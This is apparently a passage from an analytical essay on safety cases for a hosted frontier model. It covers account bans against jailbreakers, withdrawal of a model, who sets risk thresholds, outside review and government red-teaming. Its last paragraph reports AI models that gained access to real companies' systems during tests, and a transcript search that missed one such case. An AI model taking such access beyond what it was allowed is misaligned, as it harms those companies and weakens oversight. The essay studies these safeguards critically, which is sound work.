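Account bans reduce the harm attackers can do before a weakness is fixed. In the formula's example, bans cut each attacker's chance of success from 63% to 2%, but only if a banned attacker can't easily return. At 20 tries per account, someone with five accounts would get 100 tries and a nearly 10% chance of success. Alibaba's distillation campaign used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, which would make success almost certain at the same rate. Bans are therefore much better at stopping an impatient amateur than an organised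 group.

As a last resort, the developer of a hosted model can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in June within about five hours of the government's letter. A developer that had published the weights could do nothing about copies already downloaded. It could not promise to correct the release within a month, so its safety case would have to cover every attack anyone might invent later. Clymer and colleagues mention the alternative of arguing that an open model makes society better at withstanding attacks, but they leave it out of their example.

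Withdrawal protects people only if the company is willing to use it. Anthropic objected to the June order, and it loses revenue whenever Fable is offline. Its case would be more convincing if it stated in advance how severe a jailbreak must be before it withdraws the model. Its draft severity scale doesn't name such a level.

### Who should judge the case

Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues' safety case takes this threshold as given and leaves out the benefits of release, so most of the judgment about whether the benefits justify the risks is hidden in the choice of threshold. Anthropic currently sets its own thresholds, tests its own models against them and earns money if they pass.

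In the September card, Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. For known weapons, it therefore relies on a control case, arguing that Fable's filters and the need for weeks of repeated help keep the risk low. For new kinds of weapon, it relies largely on an inability case, judging "with some uncertainty" that the model cannot functionally replace the rare experts such a project would need.

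Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to be lower. According to The Next Web, it covered AI that could "significantly help" dangerous groups, until the company changed it to cover AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report says the company's models may already give such groups significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, since a lack of expertise could well be the main obstacle. But a developer that raises a threshold as its models approach it makes the threshold a weaker safeguard, and thezvi argues that such changes should be much harder to justify.

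The August report also estimates the chance of a catastrophe from a new weapon. According to thezvi, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance that it succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives a chance of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for each group. The overall range thezvi reports, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is what ten such groups would produce.

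The upper end of that range is 400 times the lower end, so it gives little guidance on whether a safeguard is good enough. Thezvi thought the figures for attempts and accidental release were far too low given the historical record, and noted that even 1 in 50 per decade would make this an extremely important risk. An outside judge would have less reason to prefer convenient numbers, though their estimates might not be any better.

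Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can already request an external review of the risk reports, but it did not request one in August. Anthropic did have Mythos 5 review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took the model 24 minutes, called the report largely faithful but described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic deserves credit for publishing that criticism, but the review was not independent because the company had trained the reviewer.

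Earlier in the year, METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says METR's staff saw a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public version of the report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Such a review is much closer to checking a safety case than an attack on a filter is. But the section covered automating AI research, so the review provides no evidence about misuse. METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 also concerned AI research.

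Outside red-teamers, by contrast, can attack Fable's filters directly, but their tests can't show how quickly Anthropic would notice a real criminal, how easily that criminal could get a new account or how many criminals are trying. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, found that evaluations across the industry mostly leave out access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends that developers report on each version of a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards for different users. For Anthropic, that would mean separate cases for Fable, for each group of Mythos users and for customers with no data retention.

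Test results also depend on who does the testing. Thezvi concluded from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better than all its bounty participants combined, but that team could still be less effective than the institute. The institute reportedly did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

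Anthropic made several commitments to the US government when it lifted its controls in June. For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, the company will give government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help them test. It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and share the repaired safeguards for independent testing. It also promised computing power for joint research and said it would work towards a voluntary industry standard.

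Government testers are a better choice than contractors paid by Anthropic, and they can compare Fable with other companies' models. But Anthropic did not promise that they could block a release or that anyone would publish their findings. The only public account of their June findings is still Anthropic's one-sentence summary. The public could rely on testers only if those testers could inspect Anthropic's monitoring records as well as attack its filters, and were free to publish an unfavourable conclusion.

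Even a sound case against misuse would not cover harm that the model itself initiates. Fable and Mythos share their weights and therefore their dispositions, and a filter that looks for malicious users may not recognise a harmful action that no user asked for. In its September assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes Claude models that gained access to real companies' systems during tests, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. The incidents show that a model can be dangerous even when its user is honest. They don't show whether Fable's filters would have prevented them, because the models were running without the cybersecurity filters, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four cases, Infosecurity Magazine reported, and the company later extended the search to 481 million. It has given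 METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.
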